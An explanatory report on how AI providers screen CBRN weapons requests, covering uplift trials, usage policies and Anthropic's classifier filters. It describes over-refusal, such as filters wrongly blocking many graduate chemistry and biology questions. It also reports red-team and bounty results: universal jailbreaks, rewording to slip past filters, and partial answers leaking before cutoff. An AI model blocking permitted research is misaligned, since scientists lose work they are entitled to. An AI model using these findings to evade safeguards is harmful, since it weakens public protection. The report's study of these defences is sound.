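# Screening AI assistants for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work

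## What is being screened and why purpose is hard to see

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, including the sciences behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their providers' usage policies forbid using them for weapons work, and the providers screen requests to enforce the ban. Screening means deciding, mostly by machine and within seconds, whether to answer a question, refuse it or flag it for a person to review.

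The screener has the text of a conversation and usually little else. A medical student and a would-be poisoner may use the same words to ask how a toxin acts on the nerves. They differ in purpose, which the text often doesn't show.

### Dual use

Knowledge or technology is dual use when it serves both peaceful work and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans. In both cases the hazardous step is part of developing the medicine, so a rule that blocked every request about growing pathogens or studying venoms would also block work on the medicine. A request's topic alone can't establish its purpose, and how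 much the topic helps depends on the field.

Nuclear weapons work is the easiest of the three to screen for. Governments classify the key knowledge of weapon design and guard the scarce materials without which a design is useless. Reactor physics, nuclear medicine and energy policy are open subjects with millions of students and practitioners, but few civilians have any reason to ask about classified weapon design. The scarcity of material also shapes how researchers imagine the threat. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test at Amazon in which volunteers planned mock attacks. The nuclear exercise was about smuggling material across a border, not building a bomb. Screening is still difficult for a company because the people who know exactly where the sensitive knowledge begins are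 not free to publish it.

Research and weapons work overlap most in biology. Much of the knowledge is in open journals, and pathogens occur in nature and multiply, so scarcity protects less than it does with uranium. Scientists who want to predict the next pandemic study what makes a virus spread or escape immunity. Some do gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Their findings can help people develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

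Chemistry poses a different problem because industry handles toxic substances every day. Workers store them, ship them, and plan for leaks, so a plant engineer may routinely ask about any of this. Gupta and colleagues count the deliberate release of toxic industrial chemicals, like that of nerve agents, as a chemical attack, so an ordinary factory product can also be used as a weapon. Toxicity alone is therefore a poor sign of weapons work, and even the treaty definition of a chemical weapon depends largely on purpose.

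Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories also use radioactive sources, so screening in this field is more like screening in chemistry than in nuclear weapons.

### The layers of screening

Providers combine several checks because no single check reliably reveals a user's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, catalogued these checks for biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

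The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse. Developers show the model examples of declined requests and reward it for declining similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, can make that capability available again.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model and label text as allowed or not. One can check the user's requests and another the model's answers. Some only flag a conversation for later review, while others act as filters that can block an answer or reroute the request. When a biology request triggers the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system falls back to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, instead of refusing the request.

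Next, staff and automated tools review flagged accounts, looking at what a user has asked over days or weeks. This can reveal a pattern that no single message contains, but someone has to define a suspicious pattern without invading users' privacy or flagging honest researchers. Review is also slower than a filter, and the user may already have the answers by the time an investigator opens the file. If the reviewers conclude that the user broke the rules, the provider can ban the account, but this doesn't stop the person from opening another.

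Under verified access, the provider checks a user's identity and institution and then loosens the safeguards for that user. Knowing who someone is and where they work provides useful evidence of purpose that the text of a request lacks, but it does not prove their intent. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still marked such identity checks as experimental. Anthropic now runs a verified access programme for life scientists.

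Stacking layers works best when they fail independently. If two layers each let through one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. The Frontier Model Forum likewise asks for guardrails with "uncorrelated failure modes". But a weapons question that reads like ordinary research may look harmless to the model, the filter and a human reviewer for the same reason. The second layer then adds much less protection than it would if the failures were unrelated.

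### False positives and misses

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags or blocks a harmless request, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through.

Reducing the number of harmful requests that a screening system misses usually increases the number of harmless ones it flags, and vice versa. A typical classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider picks a cut-off above which the system acts. On dual-use subjects, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no cut-off separates them without errors. A lower cut-off catches more requests of both kinds, and a higher one lets more of both through.

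The trade-off is harsher because harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a classifier screens one million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful questions and misses 5, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes. The provider would have to annoy many more people with mistaken flags to catch the other 5.

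How much a filter should block depends on the harm done by missing a dangerous request and by blocking a legitimate one. Anthropic judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely benign. A better classifier eases this trade-off because it separates the scores of harmful and benign requests more cleanly. After Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained the filter in August 2026, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, while the filter still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

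### The novice and the trained scientist

A screen can work well against one kind of user and badly against another. A novice who wants to recreate a known weapon has to ask for a lot of help, often in revealing terms. The agent is already on official lists, and experts can write down the sensitive steps in advance for a classifier to recognise.

A trained scientist needs less help and can ask for it in the ordinary language of the field. The work may involve an organism or molecule that is not on any list, and each request may look like part of a normal project. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), sophisticated actors use this ambiguity to keep "plausible deniability", and users who show overt malicious intent are often not very sophisticated. The scientist may not know the purpose either. The report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme,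 where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Neither questioning those researchers nor having an AI system read their requests would have revealed the programme's purpose.

Providers first designed their safeguards to stop novices. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the capability needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards mostly targeted content that might help novices recreate known bioweapons. That was a reasonable place to start if assistants help novices most. Researchers have tried to measure whether assistants help novices at all.

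### What the trials of uplift found

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI assistant than without one. The term covers good uses as well as bad ones, so a student who finishes an experiment thanks to an assistant has had uplift. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have an assistant with similar people who have only the internet.

Because models were beating experts on written tests, it became urgent to find out whether a beginner could turn the models' answers into working experiments. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

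*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run by the research group Active Site. The group randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The models were the leading ones of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and they ran without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice, not how well the screening worked.

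The assistant made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that an assistant multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

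So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, which makes its finding of "no significant difference" less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results for biology tasks done on a computer look quite different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The study was only partly randomised. Participants on the long coding tasks were assigned at random to work with or without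 AI, while the ten who did the written tests alternated between the two. The most telling figure for a screener may be that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

Both studies were about biology. Gupta and colleagues covered all four CBRN fields. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans using a search engine, a pre-release model, or one and then the other. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the uplift in radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The comparison was controlled, but the paper describes balancing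 the groups by prior experience with AI, not assigning people at random. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If that is the main barrier, a chatbot can't do much about it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely on this explanation too heavily. It distinguishes expert judgement, which takes years to develop, from basic laboratory skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected.

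Bad advice also played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, looking at a step that needed no manual skill: choosing the right materials from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants with AI as having chosen correctly because their orders included the right items. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Much of the failure had happened before manual skill mattered, at the kind of step where a better model could help.

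Models have since improved at such steps. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes of their 2025 predecessors. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, reports gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on a test of reading raw results from routine experiments. In its assessment of Fable 5, Anthropic says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The trials above tested novices using models at least a generation older, so they don't show how much a current model adds for someone who already knows the work, whose purpose is hardest for a screener to see.

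## What providers forbid in writing

A provider must define weapons work before it can screen for it. It does so in its usage policy, which applies equally to a trained virologist and a beginner. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its models, whether through the company's own apps, a cloud provider or another firm's product built on Claude. Anthropic has rewritten the weapons clause twice since 2024, and the three versions show how hard it is to ban weapons work without also banning other uses of the same knowledge.

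### Three versions of one clause

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, placed its weapons ban under a heading about illegal or highly regulated goods, beside rules on controlled drugs and human trafficking. It barred users from making, altering, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, explosives, "dangerous materials" or other systems meant to hurt or kill people. The ban didn't name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it still covered them, since a nerve agent is a weapon by any reading. However, the same sentence applied to both a home-made pistol and a weaponised virus, and people who worked with pathogens or reactors couldn't tell from it where the sensitive part of their field began.

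The second version took effect on September 15, 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, preserves its wording in *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. Anthropic now named all four CBRN categories, along with "high-yield explosives", and forbade users to synthesise or otherwise develop them. The ban also covered precursors, the ingredients used to make the final substance, and changes that help a weapon escape detection or defeat medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antidotes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced this version, explained the changes on hacking, political content and law enforcement but didn't mention weapons.

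Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic described most of the revisions as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and said they drew on misuse it had seen over the previous year, including in weapons development. The weapons section now has six items. Two contain the CBRN rules, and the other four cover weapons in general, their software, armed drones and illegal trade.

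Those two items cover much more than the 2025 wording did. The earlier ban was mainly about making a CBRN weapon, while the new one also covers acquiring, operating, testing, deploying and planning to deploy one. It now applies to explosive devices of any size, where it used to name only "high-yield explosives". Anthropic has also added a category of "weapons-critical technology". Altering an agent was a half-sentence at the end of the 2025 clause and is now a separate item with its own list of properties.

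### Purpose, technology and property

Together, the two items base their prohibitions on the user's purpose, the technology involved and the property someone wants to give an agent. Each criterion affects harmless work differently.

The clause starts with the user's purpose, forbidding anyone to design, produce or plan to deploy a CBRN weapon. Suppose a safety engineer at a chemical plant asks Claude how far a toxic cloud from a ruptured tank would drift, because the town nearby needs an evacuation plan. The engineer is allowed to ask this, but someone planning an attack would break the rule by asking for the same calculation, and a screener can't tell the two requests apart by their wording.

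The policy is also unclear about precursors. For ordinary weapons, Anthropic forbids only illegal acquisition, but the CBRN item covers acquiring weapons "or their precursors" and omits the word "illegally". Many precursors are everyday industrial chemicals. Read literally, the item forbids a purchasing clerk from using Claude to order one for a factory. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend this, and it writes elsewhere in the policy that its prohibitions don't categorically exclude any industry. But it adds that the industry's use must comply with the policy, so that statement doesn't exempt the clerk.

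The clearest examples of the technology test are in the nuclear field, where Anthropic lists the production of fissile material, enrichment and device design. Fissile material sustains the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, and enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium. In a standard reactor physics exercise, a student works out how the chain reaction in a power reactor will change. The answer depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1, dies away if it is below 1, and holds at constant power if it equals 1. The exercise passes the test because it involves neither enrichment nor device design.

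A uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium as it runs, so a student in the same course who calculates how the fuel changes over a year is literally studying the production of fissile material. Anthropic forbids "developing" the technology, which gives some protection to a student who is only learning about it. But an engineer at a company that enriches uranium for power stations does develop it. Whether the ban covers that engineer depends on how the clause is read, because Anthropic introduces the technology with the word "including" after a list of weapons. If the technology counts only as part of a weapons effort, the ban doesn't cover the engineer, but then the technology test adds little to the purpose test. If it counts on its own, the ban covers a good part of the civil fuel industry.

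Anthropic forbids users to modify, design or test a biological or chemical agent to "adjust or optimize" how deadly or transmissible it is, how severe a disease it causes, how long it lasts in the environment, or how well it resists detection or treatment. The word "adjust" covers making an agent less harmful as well as more harmful, though the rule is clearly aimed at the latter. Scientists make many live vaccines by weakening a virus until it no longer causes serious disease. That adjusts its virulence, so the rule, read literally, forbids a textbook vaccine study. It also forbids a pesticide chemist from making a compound break down faster in soil, because that adjusts how long it lasts in the environment. A hospital laboratory that checks which antibiotics still work on a patient's infection is less likely to break the rule, since it measures resistance without trying to change it.

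The main advantage of the property test over the purpose test is that a screener can apply it without knowing why someone wants the change. It also works for organisms that are on no official list, so it can catch a trained scientist whom a list of known agents would miss. The drawback is that the clause also covers well-intentioned work, such as a virologist's attempt to make a virus more transmissible in order to prepare for the next pandemic.

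Anthropic's policy permits authorised security work in its section on hacking and analysis to which people have agreed in its section on surveillance, but the weapons section has no exception for such research. A legitimate scientist therefore depends on how Anthropic chooses to read the clause. A separate set of rules allows users to connect Claude to equipment that mixes, dispenses or releases hazardous chemical or biological materials, provided that a qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it, and that the equipment enforces its own safety limits. This is some evidence that Anthropic reads the clause narrowly, because it probably would not regulate such work if it regarded all of it as weapons development.

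### Blocks, adjusted safeguards and government contracts

Some of the doubt matters less because Anthropic separates its filters from its rules. Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless questions, so a block doesn't by itself mean that the user has violated the policy. Anthropic decides on penalties separately. It may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it when it suspects a violation, whereas in 2024 it wrote that it would act if it learned of one.

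Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass its guardrails without its permission. A researcher whose question is blocked can surely reword it to make it clearer, but one who keeps rewording it until it gets past the filter may be breaking this rule, even if the original question broke none. The policy doesn't define the line between the two.

Users in some fields can apply for verified access, and Anthropic gives two programmes as examples, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Approval does not lift the weapons ban, so a verified biologist who sets out to build a weapon still violates it. Neither programme is for nuclear engineers or industrial chemists, whose ordinary work is also close to what the ban describes.

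Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its usage restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the possible harms. The usage policy does not rule out changing the weapons ban in such a contract.

In its undated support article *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it may allow selected agencies to do, but says that the ban on designing or using weapons remains. It also limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of its internal risk scale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 in 2025, so under the article's terms its strongest models since then would not qualify for any exception.

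That is hard to reconcile with what the company has said about its military customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Claude was used extensively across the department and other national security agencies, and that Anthropic had built custom models for such customers. In another statement during the same dispute, Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Because the only weapons it excluded were *fully autonomous* ones, Anthropic seems willing to accept some weapons work that its support article rules out.

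For chemical and biological weapons, the contradiction makes little practical difference. The United States has joined the treaties that ban both, and developing either is a crime under American law, so no lawful use could include it. The contradiction matters more for nuclear weapons, because the US government builds them legally. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models at the National Laboratories, some of which design and maintain the American nuclear arsenal. This doesn't show that anyone there uses Claude to work on warheads. The national security uses he named include intelligence analysis and simulation, but not weapon design. Still, the policy would let Anthropic relax the nuclear part of the ban by contract, and its only published promise not to do so is in a support article that it can edit at any time.

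### How other providers word the ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain a one-line rule against developing, procuring or using weapons, whether conventional or "CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). The wording is the same as in the *Usage policies* (2025), although OpenAI revised other parts of the document in between. The rule considers only purpose, so a vaccine researcher has less to fear from it than from Anthropic's property test, but also gets less guidance about which experiments OpenAI would regard as weapons development.

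OpenAI may also exempt specific partners from "certain restrictions" after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and it doesn't rule out exemptions from its weapons ban. National security and intelligence work needs its approval. One of OpenAI's conditions is that people keep control over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, so it evidently expects some approved customers to work close to such decisions.

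Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much more general and mentions neither weapons nor any of the CBRN categories. Its bans on helping with terrorism, violence or illegal activity would cover a would-be poisoner, and it lists instructions for synthesising illegal or regulated substances as an example of illegal activity. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Anthropic's weapons section has no such exception, though a scientist can't know in advance whether Google will grant one. When ConductAtlas captured the policy in October 2026, it was still dated December 2024, despite rapid progress in AI since then. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may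 restrict the accounts of repeat offenders and lets them appeal.

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, forbids users of its Grok assistant to develop biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction. "Weapons of mass destruction" normally includes nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a radiological device, which may contaminate only a few streets and kill few people.

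Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines. The rules for such a model come with its licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars uses related to warfare and to "nuclear industries or applications", among activities that could injure or kill people. For biology and chemistry, it refers to two American statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence. This licence lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it lists no forbidden uses.

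| Provider and text | What the wording covers | Harmless work left in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | CBRN weapons, precursors and delivery; weapons-critical technology; changes to an agent's harmful properties | Weakening a virus for a vaccine; civil enrichment |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Developing, procuring or using conventional or CBRNE weapons | Research close to an undefined "development" |
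| Google, December 2024 | Terrorism, violence and illegal activity; no mention of weapons | Work with regulated substances, unless Google makes an exception |
| SpaceXSI, late 2026 | Developing biological or chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction | Research close to an undefined "develop" |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Warfare; nuclear industries or applications; activities under US biological and chemical weapons laws | Civil nuclear power |
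| DeepSeek, R1 licence, January 2025 | No forbidden uses | None |

The providers' rules differ widely on the reactor physics exercise. OpenAI and SpaceXSI have no rule that covers it, and Anthropic's clause allows it, with some uncertainty about the follow-up. Meta's rule names the whole nuclear industry, so a power company that wanted to use Llama 4 for reactor calculations would have to argue that its work poses no risk of injury. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to use another model.

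### Once the weights are public

A user who breaks Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules can lose access to the assistant. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can read the request, block the answer and close the account. It can also change the rules for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

None of this works for a model on someone else's computer, because the developer never sees the questions, has no account to close and can't take back the file. Meta forbids users of Llama 4 to remove its safety measures, but has no technical means of stopping someone who does so in private. It provides an email address for reporting violations, so it depends on other people noticing them. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that Meta renamed its hosted service the Meta Model API in July 2026 and restructured the terms, but those terms apply to customers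 who send requests to Meta, not to copies of Llama 4 that people downloaded earlier.

A developer that learns an identifiable company is breaking its licence can still withdraw permission to use the model or go to court. It can also ask a website to take down a modified copy that breaches the terms. Firms that host open models for paying customers have a reputation and a business to protect, and they can add their own filters and rules. These measures constrain people who want to stay within the law. They mean very little to someone preparing a chemical or biological attack, who already faces a long prison sentence and won't be put off by a claim for breach of contract. Under a permissive licence such as DeepSeek's, the developer wouldn't have that claim, and only the criminal law would apply.

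## How a filter for weapons questions is built and tested

Much of Anthropic's usage policy depends on the user's purpose, so a classifier can't apply it directly. The company first has to translate its ban on weapons work into kinds of content that a classifier can recognise in text. It calls the resulting filters Constitutional Classifiers and has described two generations, one from early 2025 and one from January 2026.

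In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice can't tell wrong answers from right ones, and so couldn't complete a long project with a trick that works only once or yields vague and garbled answers.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

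The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but forbidding recipes for mustard gas. The published chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the substances on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. The rule applies regardless of purpose, so a defence researcher and a terrorist who ask for the same forbidden thing get the same result.

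The list of allowed content is much longer. It covers cooking, batteries, water purification, laboratory safety and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", so a history student can ask what a nerve agent is. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to leave those to other safeguards. Training on examples of allowed content improved the classifier's resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless content more reliably can use a lower cut-off without blocking too much.

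The next step is to turn the rules into training examples. Anthropic used an internal model without safety training to write questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and used another model to remove any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, restyled some to resemble known jailbreaks, and added ordinary harmless questions from contractors. When specialists change a rule, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real users to ask the new kind of question.

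Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this material to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier checks the answer while the assistant is still writing it, and gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word). It learned in training to predict, from every partial answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passes the cut-off, the system stops the answer immediately. The stop has to come early because the system can't take back what the user has already read. In one test, harmful content reached the user before the stop in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

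The researchers set the cut-offs at the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. They measured false positives on public collections of ordinary chats and of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. They also found that starting from a model without safety training worked better, because a model already trained to refuse applied a broader definition of harm, which interfered with the narrow one in the constitution.

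### The first version under attack

The 2025 results come from two different systems whose numbers are easily confused. The first was a prototype that Anthropic built to be as strong as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They tried to get the system to answer ten CBRN questions, and a grading program compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have written. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. Across all attempts, the most successful participant got six answers at full detail.

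However, the prototype behind the most impressive red-teaming result of 2025 refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Few customers would put up with that, so Anthropic couldn't have used the filter.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers that needed less computing. Anthropic tested it on thousands of machine-made jailbreak attempts. Claude's own training stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%. Across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. Running the assistant took 23.7% more computing.

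The average error rate across all users also doesn't show how often the classifiers wrongly flag chemists' questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On chemistry questions from real users, they blocked 3.4% that Claude itself would have answered. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, which cost more to run, made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. This suggests that some of the mistakes occur because small models are weak at chemistry.

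In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its filter for chemical weapons questions to the public for a week and challenged people to get eight questions past it. According to Anthropic, 339 people got at least one question past the filter, and they spent about 3,700 hours in total trying. Nobody got all eight past it in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them using what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

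The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grading program whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have corrected them as weaknesses appeared.

### A cheap check that escalates

The original classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, but an answer such as "yes, but for twice as long" may be harmless or harmful depending on the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Red teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. But screening took 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer.

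The team reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can have a low cut-off because a harmless question flagged by mistake only gets a second check, which the user normally doesn't notice. In an early version, the first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, and the whole system, with other improvements, used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

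The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. A language model works by turning text into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, from which it computes the next word. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and the model has to calculate them anyway. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

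Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, and the function σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how much less computation a probe takes. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model used as the classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

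Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. A simple method would penalize the probe for giving those paragraphs a low harm score. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could still score a harmless opening low. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm.

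When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination did better than either part alone, probably because the two make different mistakes, as stacked safeguards need to. Their scores on a set of jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

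Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | High-risk weaknesses found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
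| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the new system needs less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first version. During December 2025, the new system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

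The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the small sample of early 2025. In the comparison above, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of production queries. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer queries.

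The evidence also doesn't yet show that the last system is the hardest to break. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. If it had been no better than the two-stage system, they would still have found one high-risk weakness or none about half the time. If it had been as weak as the previous generation, the chance of that result would have been about one in nine. These odds treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater. Bounty participants also found no method that matched an unprotected model on all eight questions for the two-stage system, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

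### How many alarms are false

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter that refuses only 0.05% of queries raises mostly false alarms. If 10 queries in every million were harmful and the filter caught 95% of them, only 9 or 10 of its roughly 500 refusals would be correct. This is only an illustration, because the harm rate is invented and the catch rate comes from the first version's chemistry test.

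In a million conversations, 10 of them harmful, the filter catches 9 or 10 of the harmful ones. It also flags 0.05% of the rest, which produces about 500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 54 is real. If the false-positive rate were 0.38%, the filter would catch the same number of harmful conversations but raise about 3,800 false alarms, and only one alarm in 400 would be real. The proportion also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If they were ten times as common, about one alarm in six would be real at the 0.05% rate. Estimating how likely an alarm is to be real therefore requires at least a rough idea of the prevalence.

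Whether one correct alarm in 54 is good enough depends on how the provider responds. If it only blocks an answer, 500 people in a million lose a little time. If it closes accounts or calls the police, it would wrong dozens of people for each one it correctly identified. Someone has to read the conversation before the provider does either, which is manageable for 500 conversations but may not be for 3,800.

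A person planning a weapon would ask many questions and might set off the filter repeatedly, but so might a scientist, because false alarms don't fall at random. The first version flagged a quarter of the graduate-level chemistry questions, so a toxicologist could set it off every week. If false alarms were random, a harmless user with 50 conversations would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of setting off two, and repeated alarms would be better evidence than a single one. Because they aren't, a list of the most frequently flagged accounts would contain many scientists as well as the people Anthropic is looking for.

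### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

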